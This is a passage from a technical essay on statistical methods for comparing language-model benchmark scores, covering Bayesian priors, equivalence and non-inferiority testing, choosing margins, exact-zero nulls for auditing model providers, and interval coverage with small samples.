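| Normal, standard deviation 5 points | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
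| Normal, standard deviation 2 points | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 point | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

A developer with a stake in the result could go further and centre the prior on a 3-point lead for A. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that would give a probability of 0.956 that A is better by more than 1 point, just enough to pass the 0.95 rule.

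Luettgau and colleagues reply that others can criticize a prior once it is stated, and that evaluators usually know something beforehand, such as how other models by the same developer performed. They recommend mildly informative priors, which rule out absurd values without dominating the data, and checking what results the prior would predict. The last row of the table, which fits the earlier case where A is B with a small adjustment, shows why such knowledge matters. Since past adjustments changed little, an observed 3-point lead is mostly luck. Using a flat prior would leave out that track record and give a 92% chance of an improvement of more than 1 point.

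A flat prior also implies something about how much two systems differ. The uniform prior that Sadeqi Azer and colleagues used for each system's accuracy gives the two systems only a 2% chance of being within 1 point of each other. They describe the choice of prior as a compromise between the analyst's beliefs and the audience's, and suggest more concentrated priors for readers who already know roughly how accurate such systems are. Even their most concentrated example, centred near 75% accuracy, implies that two systems typically differ by about 17 points. To express the belief that two models are close, an evaluator needs a prior on the difference itself.

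With enough data, reasonable priors lead to much the same conclusion. If A led by 3.0 points on 10,000 questions, even the most sceptical prior in the table would give a probability of 0.97 that A is better by more than 1 point. With 200 questions, the flat prior gives 0.73, but the normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 points gives 0.46. The choice of prior therefore matters especially for the institute's framework, which Luettgau and colleagues recommend for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

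A prior described as "mildly informative" can still have a large influence on the estimates. In one analysis, the prior assumes that a model's success rates in different fields will usually be within a few percentage points of each other, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Thousands of questions were enough to override the prior, but with 20 questions in each field, the prior would have pulled the two estimates close together.

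Checking several priors helps only if they differ enough. Benavoli and colleagues compared classifiers across all 54 data sets using a prior worth about one additional data set. They found that changing it to either extreme barely affected the results, and the probability in favour of AODE over naive Bayes stayed between 0.888 and 0.904. This is a weak check because one data set has little influence against 54. Even so, the change moved the probability in another comparison, between a version of naive Bayes and the J48 variant, from 0.961 to 0.944, below the 0.95 threshold.

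A more useful check is to calculate how sceptical a reader would have to be to reject the conclusion. In the small benchmark, a reader whose prior is normal and centred on zero will be less than 95% sure that A is better if the prior's standard deviation is below about 1.9 points. Readers can compare this standard deviation with past differences between similar models.

Some developers of evaluation tools prefer not to use a prior. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software library evalstats, uses non-Bayesian methods, although it acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. An evaluator who does use a prior can make manipulation harder by fixing the prior before the evaluation and publishing the observed difference and its standard error. Readers who disagree with the prior can then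 recalculate the probabilities with their own.

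## The case for testing against a difference that matters

An evaluator can also keep the significance test, along with its limit on errors, and change only the value being tested. In 1954, Hodges and Lehmann proposed testing whether a difference exceeds "the smallest difference of practical interest". The psychologist Daniël Lakens takes up their proposal in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*.

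Such a test avoids the critics' main objection, that enough questions make any difference significant. If A's true lead is 0.3 points and the evaluator tests whether it exceeds 1 point, adding questions makes a significant result less likely, and the p-value approaches 1. So a developer can't make a trivial improvement significant by using a bigger benchmark. Some psychologists deal with Meehl's crud factor in the same way. They test whether a correlation exceeds 0.1 instead of zero, because smaller correlations are common for uninteresting reasons.

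### Three tests with a margin

A *minimum-effect test* checks whether A is better than B by more than the margin *m*. The null hypothesis is that A's lead is *m* or less, and the evaluator calculates z = (d − m)/SE, where *d* is the observed difference.

A *non-inferiority test* checks whether A is at least as good as B, or worse by less than the margin m. It suits a company that would switch to A because A is cheaper. The test statistic is z = (d + m)/SE.

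An *equivalence test* checks whether the two models are within the margin m of each other. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks whether the difference is above −m and whether it is below +m. The evaluator concludes that the models are equivalent only if both results are significant, and needs to report only the larger p-value.

With a margin of 1 point, the small and large benchmarks give these p-values:

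| Null hypothesis | Small benchmark | Large benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The true difference is exactly zero | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| A leads by 1 point or less (minimum-effect test) | 0.083 | above 0.999 |
| A trails by 1 point or more (non-inferiority test) | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| The models differ by 1 point or more (equivalence test) | 0.917 | below 0.001 |

The tests lead to the same conclusions as the intervals did earlier. The small benchmark shows only non-inferiority, and the large one shows equivalence.

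Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, points out that an equivalence test at the 0.05 level declares equivalence exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the equivalence band. That interval runs from 0.06 to 0.54 points on the large benchmark and from 0.6 to 5.4 on the small one. The evaluator uses a 90% interval because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate. These rates don't add up to 10%, because the true difference can't lie beyond both edges of the band. If A's true lead is 1 point or more, the evaluator wrongly declares equivalence only if the test against +1 is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time.

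No result on 1,000 questions could have shown that A and B were equivalent to within 1 point. Even if they had tied, the 90% interval would have extended 2.4 points on either side of zero. At their rate of disagreement, a tie would show equivalence only with about 5,700 questions or more.

Some real comparisons are both significant and equivalent, as with the large benchmark. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compares each model's scores in the two languages. Four models had significantly different scores, but the paper calls them "practically equivalent" because the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the equivalence margin of 10.

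### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Drug companies once tested for zero difference to show that a generic drug matched the original. They declared the drugs equivalent if the result was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference that mattered. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that this rule can favor a less precise study over a more precise one. In a small study with a margin of 20 units, an observed difference of 10 counts as equivalent if its standard error is 6. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant, so the company cannot claim equivalence. Two one-sided tests reverse both conclusions, because the 90% interval crosses the margin in the less precise study (−0.9 to 20.9) but stays within it in the more precise one (6.4 to 13.6).

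Compression stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run. Developers of compressed AI models often make a similar claim, that the loss of accuracy is negligible, with even less support. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims in research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None stated a margin in advance, and ten gave no number.

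Singh also analysed 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, using a margin of 2 points. Among the older comparisons, 4.9% showed equivalence, 26.5% showed a significant difference and 69% showed neither. Among newer ones from a single vendor, 17.2% showed equivalence, 6.1% showed a significant difference and 78% showed neither. Most of these evaluations were too small to establish either equivalence or a difference.

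The number of questions needed for an equivalence test with 80% power, if the two models are in fact equally good, is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × D / m²

where *D* is again the models' rate of disagreement and *m* is the margin as a proportion. For A and B, with *D* at 21%, showing equivalence within 1 point takes about 18,000 questions. A non-inferiority test needs about 13,000, because 0.84 replaces 1.28 in the formula.

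Singh mistakenly uses 0.84 for equivalence tests too. An equivalence test can fail at either edge of the band, but Singh's formula accounts for only one, so the power is 60% instead of the intended 80%. For MMLU, where compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 14% of questions, Singh calculates that evaluators need 8,656 questions for a margin of 1 point, 2,164 for 2 points and 962 for 3 points. The formula above, which follows Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017), gives about 12,000, 3,000 and 1,300. Singh's figures are correct for a non-inferiority test, which may be all a user of a compressed model needs.

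As with the two models on MT-Bench, models with equal scores could still behave differently. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

### Two recent applications

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether language models can detect changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered the models' internal activity in some trials but not others, then asked the models whether anything had changed. The outcome measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model's report ranks an altered trial above an unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so 50% is chance.

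In the largest set of experiments, with 11,216 paired trials on two models, the result was about 50.07%. The 95% interval for d′, a related measure of discrimination that is zero at chance, ran from 0.0017 to 0.0062, so a test against exact chance would have been significant. Ferrara makes the critics' point about large samples and rejects that test because it "answers a question we are not asking".

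Ferrara instead looked for the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would succeed at the 0.05 level, which was 0.11 percentage points. With a margin of 0.15 the p-value was below 0.0001, and with a margin of 0.1 it was 0.081. In general, the smallest margin at this level is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. For A and B, this margin is 5.4 points on the small benchmark and 0.54 on the large one.

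With this method, the researcher doesn't have to choose a margin, but someone still has to judge whether 0.11 points is small. Ferrara argues that it is, because a model at 50.1% would rank only one extra pair correctly in every thousand, and no monitoring system could use a signal that weak. A bigger problem is that the bound depends on how Ferrara treated unreadable answers. Leaving them out gives a d′ of 0.0039. Counting them as showing no sign of a detected change gives −0.1217. That shift is about 32 times the size of the original estimate, so the new estimate falls far outside a margin less than twice the estimated effect.

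Many evaluators use language models to grade answers against a list of criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three such models with a possible substitute, Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, on nine sets of answers that humans had also graded. The language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev.

They called a difference in accuracy significant if its 95% interval excluded zero, and said two graders were at parity if the 90% interval lay within 5 points of zero. Of the 27 comparisons, 8 were significant, 8 were at parity and 11 were inconclusive. Jev was more accurate in 4 of the significant comparisons and less accurate in the other 4.

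Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that Jev can often replace a language model, partly because it was so rarely significantly worse. That is weaker evidence than parity, because Jev could be more than 5 points worse in some of the inconclusive comparisons. Someone who wants the cheaper grader needs only non-inferiority, which Jev's four leads and eight cases of parity establish in at least 12 of the 27 comparisons.

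### Choosing the margin

The main difficulty with all these tests is deciding how large a difference matters. Schuirmann wrote that this should be decided by experts in medicine and drug science, "not by the statistician!" Lakens notes that regulators often set this margin for drugs. Evaluators of AI models usually have to choose their own.

The simplest choice is a fixed number, such as 1 point of accuracy. Williams warns that the importance of 1 point depends on how accurate the models already are. Going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of the errors, while going from 75% to 76% removes only one in 25. The contrast is greater when a task has many steps. If an AI agent must get ten independent steps right, improving from 95% to 96% on each step raises its chance of finishing the task from 60% to 66%. Improving from 75% to 76% raises it from 5.6% to 6.4%. But for a company that answers separate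 questions and loses the same amount on every error, 1 point is worth the same at either level because it prevents 10,000 errors per million questions.

For scores that are harder to interpret, Williams describes a standard margin of one tenth of the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences, which is half of what Cohen classed as a small effect. For A and B the standard deviation is 46 points, so the margin would be 4.6 points. Two models separated by 3.0 points on 10,000 questions, with a 90% interval from 2.2 to 3.8, would then count as practically equivalent, although a company with a 1-point margin would have good reason to switch.

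A standardised margin also changes for reasons unrelated to how much a point matters. If A and B disagreed on only 5% of questions, the margin would be 2.2 points. Averaging several attempts at each question would shrink it too, because that reduces the standard deviation. Lakens advises researchers who want to avoid this to set the margin in raw units.

*SELU* (Peña and Herbold, 2025) compares language models across software engineering tasks using a margin of this kind. It defines the margin as a tenth of Cohen's *d*, which is the observed gap divided by the standard deviation. Taken literally, that would make the margin wider when the gap was larger, so the intended margin is presumably a tenth of the standard deviation. On that reading, a larger gap is treated as negligible when the models' scores vary more between tasks. The margin is about 1.3 points for two versions of Llama 3.2, whose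 scores vary relatively little, and 2.7 points for BERT large and RoBERTa large, whose scores vary much more.

Other rules of thumb are looser still. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) mentions a common rule of half a standard deviation, which would have allowed a difference of up to 0.44 on its five-point rating scale. It uses a limit of 0.25 instead, and the 90% interval for the difference, from 0.002 to 0.229, falls just within that limit.

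Human judgement can provide a margin with a clearer meaning. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) partly follows Szymański and Gorman's recommendation to base the margin on disagreement between annotators. It justifies a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale by noting that annotators typically disagree by more than that. But disagreements about single translations partly average out over many translations, so a gap of less than 3 points between two systems could still be real and noticeable.

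Medical researchers find out how large a difference matters by asking patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale for back pain, the change at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". For AI models, the equivalent would be the smallest gap in scores that users notice in their own work.

A company can also calculate the margin from its costs. Let *C* be the one-off cost of switching to A, *N* the number of requests the company expects to send before it next changes models, *c* the extra price of A per request, and *v* the value of one more correct answer. Switching pays off if A's lead exceeds

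m = (C/N + c) / v

Suppose switching costs $20,000, the company expects 20 million requests, both models cost the same to run, and a correct answer is worth 10 cents. The margin is then 1 point. With 200 million requests, it falls to 0.1 points. With 20 million requests but A 0.2 cents cheaper per request, the margin is −1 point, so the company gains from switching unless A is worse by more than 1 point. The company can therefore use the same calculation to decide whether it needs a minimum-effect test or a non-inferiority test.

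A company that knows its costs this well might not need a test. It could compare its best estimate of A's lead with the margin, as in the Bayesian calculation earlier. If it also requires a significant result, it will stay with B unless the evidence for A is strong. That makes sense if a bad switch would do much more harm than a missed improvement, or if the evidence comes from A's developer.

When neither theory nor costs provide a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the researcher has enough data to test. With 1,000 questions and A and B's rate of disagreement, that is about 4.2 points. This margin shows readers which differences the data can rule out, but Lakens accepts that a smaller difference might matter to someone else.

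### Margins chosen after seeing the results

One practical advantage of testing against zero is that a developer can't adjust it to suit the results. Small changes to a nonzero margin can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests whether different ways of routing text through a language model lead to equally good predictions. It found that 5 of 10 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on its measure of prediction error, and that all 10 were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

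Singh's audit had the same problem. Singh originally planned to apply a margin of 2 points to every claim, but then decided to use each source's own largest reported loss as its margin. For ten days, the published result was that four of the claims used too few questions. Singh later withdrew this reading because nobody had adopted the measured losses as margins. With the uniform margin, one of the 11 claims that could be assessed used too few questions.

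Psychologists often don't justify their margins. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, cite a review in which only 23 of 122 studies that used equivalence tests justified the margin. They suspect that some researchers turned to equivalence tests only after failing to find a significant difference. In their own review of minimum-effect tests, they found that some researchers set the margin after collecting the data and others did not make clear when they set it.

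A numerical claim can still be reliable when the margin is chosen late. If B's developer sees the small benchmark's results and then picks a margin of 5.5 points, it is still reasonable to say that the models differ by less than 5.5 points, since the 90% interval ends at 5.4. But the developer can no longer justify calling the models "equivalent", because almost any two models are equivalent by some margin, and nobody had decided beforehand that a 5-point difference was unimportant.

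Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the margin in advance and showing how the result changes with other margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 points beforehand and also reports results for 3 and 7. Rao and Callison-Burch say they chose their 5-point margin after the fact, and they list the smallest margin each comparison would support. A reader who can tolerate a loss of only 2 points can therefore check which of the 8 cases of parity still hold.

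## Can the true difference be exactly zero?

Exact equality is a serious possibility when evaluators compare things that ought to be identical, such as one model hosted by two companies, or a model before and after a software update. Critics of the exact null argue that two models with different weights, by contrast, almost never have exactly equal true scores.

| Comparison | Can the true difference be exactly zero? | What to compare |
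|---|---|---|
| The same weights at two providers | Yes, if the number format, software and hardware also match | Output distributions to check identity, average scores to check quality |
| A software change meant to alter nothing | Usually only nearly | Average scores, or the outputs themselves if they are repeatable |
| A placebo | Yes, if the model and its input stay the same | Either |
| Pure guessing | Yes, if the right answers are in random positions | Average scores |

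### The same weights at two providers

Several companies may sell access to the same openly available model. Their customers can't see whether a company has altered it, for example by compressing it to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks for this with a significance test. The null hypothesis is that, for a chosen set of prompts, answers from the company's version have the same distribution as answers from the original model.

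They collect answers from both sources and measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where the text matches. The test statistic is a distance:

distance = S_PP + S_QQ − 2 × S_PQ

Here S_PP is the average similarity between two answers from the original weights, S_QQ is the average between two of the provider's answers, and S_PQ is the average between one answer from each. If the distributions are the same, the three averages differ only by chance and the distance is close to zero.

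In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 endpoints (one model at one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models produced the same distribution of outputs as the weights Meta released, and they detected a difference in 11. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though GPT-3.5 Turbo is a different company's model.

Even an honest provider's model may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that switching between two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, can change a model's answer to the same prompt on the same hardware. Gao and colleagues allowed for rounding by flagging an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of the model.

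Average scores can fail to reveal a change of model. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B and a heavily compressed version of it had similarly poor scores on HumanEval, but the first wrote incorrect code and the second wrote nonsense. But a test that compares output distributions can reject equality for a trivial reason. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traces one provider's deviation to a missing space at the start of its answers. A customer who cares only about accuracy should compare average scores.

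Some differences are so large that the choice of test hardly matters. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three unofficial resellers of commercial models. On the medical benchmark MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that one cannot infer the cause from such a gap.

### Updates and placebos

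Moving a model to faster software or different chips often changes its answers slightly, even when the developer wants them to stay the same. With limited precision, the result of adding several numbers depends on the order of the additions, and that order can depend on how many users' requests the server handles together in a batch. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) identifies varying batch size as the largest source of unrepeatable answers. Even a model that always picks the most probable word can change its answer when two words are almost equally probable.

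*When LLMs get significantly worse* measures the effect on Llama 3.1 8B using 25,282 questions. The first four rows below show changes that in theory should make no difference. The last row shows a form of compression, which does alter the model.

| Change | Answers that flipped between right and wrong | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Different serving software | 2.8% | +0.08 |
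| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 |
| An older type of GPU | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| Compression to 8 bits (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 |

None of the five showed a significant loss of accuracy. The second run works like a placebo, because the true difference is exactly zero if the server's workload is similar both times. That is less certain for the next three rows, because a different chip or program may round in a consistently different way and so favour one answer on near-tied questions. Still, the true difference can't exceed the long-run share of answers that flip, and it will be far smaller if the flips go about equally often in both directions.

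A placebo that changes the model's input is a weaker example of an exactly zero difference. Suppose a researcher compares an instruction meant to improve reasoning with a meaningless sentence of the same length. The meaningless sentence also shifts the model's probabilities a little, so its effect is probably not exactly zero. A placebo that changes nothing is useful for checking the test. Over many repetitions, a test at the 0.05 level should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. If it does so more often, the evaluator has probably underestimated the standard error.

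*When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends comparing average accuracy, because some answers flip even when nothing is wrong and there is no natural null hypothesis for how many should flip. This comparison suits a developer who cares about overall quality. A customer who relies on particular answers might still object to the compressed model, because the result changed on about 2,200 questions even though the score stayed almost the same.

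Developers can avoid statistical tests by making the software repeatable, so that the same input always gives the same output. They can then compare outputs directly, and a single mismatch proves that something changed. Repeatability can slow the software down. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a case where it cut the throughput of a server running Llama-3 models by up to 52%. *Vosti* (2026), which presents a way to specify and verify repeatable inference, says the whole system has to be repeatable, including the scheduler that decides which requests to process together.

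Customers usually can't inspect the software, so they have to monitor a model from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the prompt "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first word of the reply. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Its formal null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, but for live monitoring they flagged only shifts that were above a minimum size and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

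Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* and found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. The provider confirmed in its changelog that one of these changes was a switch to an entirely different model.

### Different models with equal averages

Two unrelated models can also have exactly equal true scores. Suppose each question has four options in random order and neither model has any information about which is right. Any way of choosing then succeeds exactly 25% of the time, even if one model always picks the first option and the other picks at random. The true difference is zero although the output distributions have little in common, so the evaluator should compare average scores. The order must be random because if option C were right 28% of the time, a model that always picked C would have a true score of 28%.

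Such cases are rare outside tests of whether an ability exists at all. The statistician Joseph Kadane wrote in 1987 that he had looked for about 15 years and found only one exact null hypothesis he might seriously believe, which came from a test of an astrologer. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) quotes him alongside similar remarks by other statisticians.

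Once models do better than chance, nothing pushes their average scores towards exact equality. Rounding can produce ties that would have probability zero in theory. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) studied 131 endpoints and, for 78% of them, found prompts on which the most probable words appeared to be tied. But those ties are between two words on one prompt, and an average over a large population of questions can take far more values, so rounding will seldom make two models' averages equal.

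### When the benchmark contains every question that matters

Suppose a company will only ever ask the 1,000 questions in the small benchmark, and A and B each give the same answer every time they are asked a given question. If A gets 700 right and B gets 670, A is better by exactly 3 points. As Kotawala notes, the gap is then a fixed quantity and no test is needed. Exact ties are quite possible in this case, as with some of Singh's compressed models and their originals, but the evaluator can see them directly.

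The same scores may be poor evidence about other questions. Wang gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right, where each model always gives the same answer to the same question. The second is better for someone who needs only those 100 answers, but the first could easily score higher on another 100 questions.

If the answers vary from run to run, there is something to test again, but it is a different hypothesis: that A and B would have equal averages over endless attempts at these same questions. Only the prediction noise counts. Wang finds that on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from prediction noise is typically at least twice the standard error from the choice of questions. If it is exactly twice as large for A and B, prediction noise makes up four fifths of the variance, and

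SE = sqrt(0.8 × 0.2091 / 1,000) = 0.0129, or 1.29 points

The 3-point lead then has a p-value of 0.020 instead of 0.038. With 100 attempts per question, this standard error would fall to 0.13 points. More attempts could never reduce the standard error for the true difference, which covers all similar questions, below 0.65 points.

Restricting the comparison to these questions doesn't make exact equality more plausible for two different models. Their average chances of success over the 1,000 questions would still have to be exactly the same.

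### Giving exact zero a real probability

When equality is a serious possibility, the prior should put some probability on a difference of exactly zero and spread the rest over a continuous range. The smooth priors used earlier can't do this, because they give every individual value zero probability.

Suppose the evaluator gives zero a probability of one half and spreads the other half normally around zero, with a standard deviation τ of 2 points. The *Bayes factor* measures how well the exact null predicts the observed gap, compared with the average prediction of the alternative:

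BF = sqrt(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + SE²))

A Bayes factor (BF) below 1 is evidence for a difference, and one above 1 is evidence for zero difference. Since the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the posterior probability that the difference is exactly zero is BF/(1 + BF).

| | Small benchmark | Large benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference (points) | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| p-value | 0.038 | 0.038 |
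| Fit of a zero difference (best possible fit = 1) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average fit of the alternative | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Bayes factor | 0.42 | 1.64 |
| Posterior probability of exactly zero | 0.29 | 0.62 |

The same p-value therefore counts against equality on the small benchmark and in favour of it on the large one. Zero fits both results equally badly, at about two standard errors from the observed gap, but the alternative, which predicts differences of around 2 points, fits the large benchmark's result worse than the small one's. The small benchmark's 95% confidence interval contains 47% of the alternative's probability, while the large benchmark's much narrower interval contains only 11%. Most of the differences the alternative predicts are too big to produce a gap of 0.3 points on 100,000 questions.

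Dennis Lindley described this conflict in 1957 and called it a paradox. As Cousins recounts, Harold Jeffreys had already noted the underlying pattern in 1939. When the standard error is much smaller than τ, the formula is approximately

BF ≈ (τ/SE) × exp(−z²/2)

If the number of questions increases while the p-value stays fixed, z stays the same and SE shrinks, so the Bayes factor grows with the square root of the number of questions. With 10 million questions and p = 0.038, the probability of exact equality would be 0.94. Any p-value, however small, would favour the null if there were enough questions.

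The p-value can also mislead at ordinary sample sizes. Berger and Sellke (1987) showed that a p-value of 0.05 leaves the null with a probability of at least about 0.3 if the prior gives the null a probability of one half and spreads the rest symmetrically, with larger differences never more probable than smaller ones. For A and B, the probability of equality is at least 0.28 on both benchmarks under any normal prior centred on zero. A customer who treats p = 0.038 as near-proof that a provider changed the model overrates the evidence.

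The result depends heavily on τ, as M. S. Bartlett pointed out in 1957 in a correction to Lindley:

| Standard deviation of the alternative (points) | Probability of exactly zero, small benchmark | Probability of exactly zero, large benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

With smooth priors, more data gradually makes the choice of prior unimportant. Here, the result on the large benchmark is more sensitive to that choice than the result on the small one. An evaluator can't avoid the choice by using a flat prior either. Villa and Walker (2015) explain in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that the probability of the null approaches 1 as the prior under the alternative spreads out.

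### How much weight does equality deserve?

Casella and Berger objected to giving the null hypothesis a probability of one half, since researchers don't usually run experiments that they expect to fail half the time. The objection is fair when a developer tests a new model, but less so for checks that nothing has changed. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, 20 of the 31 endpoints passed, so one half is a reasonable starting point for an unfamiliar provider.

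For routine monitoring, one half may be far too low a prior probability that nothing has changed. The two monitoring studies imply that an endpoint has roughly a 2% to 5% chance of a detectable change in any given week. If a weekly check produced the small benchmark's result, and changes typically shift the score by about 2 points in either direction, the probability that nothing had changed would still be between 90% and 96%. A customer who complained to the provider whenever the p-value was below 0.05 would mostly be complaining about noise, which is a good reason to use a much stricter threshold.

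The null in these checks need not be exactly zero. Cousins quotes a 1963 paper that describes it as "a hazily defined small region rather than a point". The calculation works almost as well if that region is much narrower than the standard error, as it may be when two chips differ only in how they round. With enough questions, though, the test would detect the effect of rounding, and the evaluator would need a margin, as in any other comparison. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues say that Bayesian statisticians usually relax strict equality in this way, and *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that replacing the point with an interval also avoids Lindley's paradox.

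Unless two separately trained models are both guessing, nothing in their design or track record suggests that their true scores are equal, so there is no reason to put a lump of probability on zero. If A and B are such models, the 0.62 for the large benchmark reflects a prior that few people would hold. A smooth prior with the same standard deviation gives a 98% probability that A is better and more than 99.9% that the gap is less than 1 point. The critics' premise holds for these comparisons, which include most of those on public leaderboards. It does not hold for someone checking a provider or a software update, who has good reason to start from the hypothesis that nothing changed.

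## When samples are small, questions are related or many models are compared

An evaluator who replaces the significance test with an interval or a posterior probability can still get the wrong answer, because all three usually depend on the same standard error. The usual formula for the standard error assumes a fairly large sample of independent questions, which many benchmarks don't have. Even with the right standard error, an evaluator who compares many models and picks the leader will tend to overestimate its performance.

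### Small samples

Statisticians judge a method for calculating intervals by its *coverage*, the share of its intervals that contain the true value. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured coverage on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0% and 100%. For each score, they simulated 200 sets of right-or-wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which gave 80,000 data sets with known true scores.

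With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with fewer questions, partly because small samples often contain only right or only wrong answers. The usual interval then has no width and misses the true score. In this simulation, every number of right answers from zero to *n* is equally likely, so this happens in 2 of every *n* + 1 data sets, which is half of those with 3 questions, 6% of those with 30 and 2% of those with 100.

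Suppose a model answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly. The formula gives a standard error of sqrt(1 × 0 / 30) = 0, as if the true score were certainly 100%. Yet a model with a true score of 90% gets 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time, and one with a true score of 95% does so 21% of the time. Other methods give more sensible intervals:

| Method | 95% interval for 30 out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100% to 100% |
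| Wilson | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The Wilson interval contains every possible true score that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from that true score instead of the observed one. Its lower end here is 30/(30 + 1.96²). The Clopper–Pearson interval starts at the true score that would produce 30 right answers 2.5% of the time. The Bayesian interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, so it excludes 100%, even though that score fits the data best. An interval of the most probable scores would run from 90.8% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

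Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose A and B answer 30 questions and disagree on four, with A right each time. A leads by 13.3 points, and the usual paired interval runs from 1.2 to 25.5 points, which suggests that A is better. But an exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.125, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Testing against exactly zero difference has a practical advantage here, because under that null each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model, so the evaluator can calculate the p-value without a normal approximation.

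Evaluators can also adjust the interval with a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the usual formula. The interval becomes −1.9 to 26.9 points for the 30 questions and stays at 0.2 to 5.8 points for the small benchmark.

Ian Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* is mainly about correcting for errors by AI judges, but it also tests interval methods on samples of 15 to 100 items. One method, the bootstrap, redraws the questions at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting differences. This table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for the difference between two models with right-or-wrong scores. In each cell, the first figure is for simulated data and the second is for random subsets of real benchmark results.

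| Questions | Bootstrap | Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method | Bonett–Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.9% / 83.0% | 98.6% / 97.1% | 99.2% / 98.2% |
| 30 | 76.4% / 91.0% | 98.0% / 96.6% | 98.3% / 97.5% |
| 50 | 82.8% / 93.5% | 97.3% / 96.1% | 97.5% / 96.9% |
| 100 | 88.6% / 95.5% | 95.7% / 96.2% | 96.7% / 96.8% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions. The figures support that advice for 15 or 30 questions, but on real data the bootstrap was nearly accurate with 50 questions and fully accurate with 100. It did worse on the simulated data because Arawjo deliberately included very lopsided cases. In one, the models disagree on 8% of questions and the same model wins each time. A sample of 15 questions then has a 29% chance of containing no disagreements, in which case the bootstrap interval has zero width.

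Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price to the Bayesian method partly because its worst-case coverage was higher (91.7% compared with 89.0%). The Bayesian method also gets worse beyond about 125 questions, probably because of how Bowyer and colleagues compute the posterior. They draw 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weight each by how well it fits the data. With more data, fewer candidates fit well, so the result depends on a handful of them. A better algorithm would fix this without changing the model or the prior.

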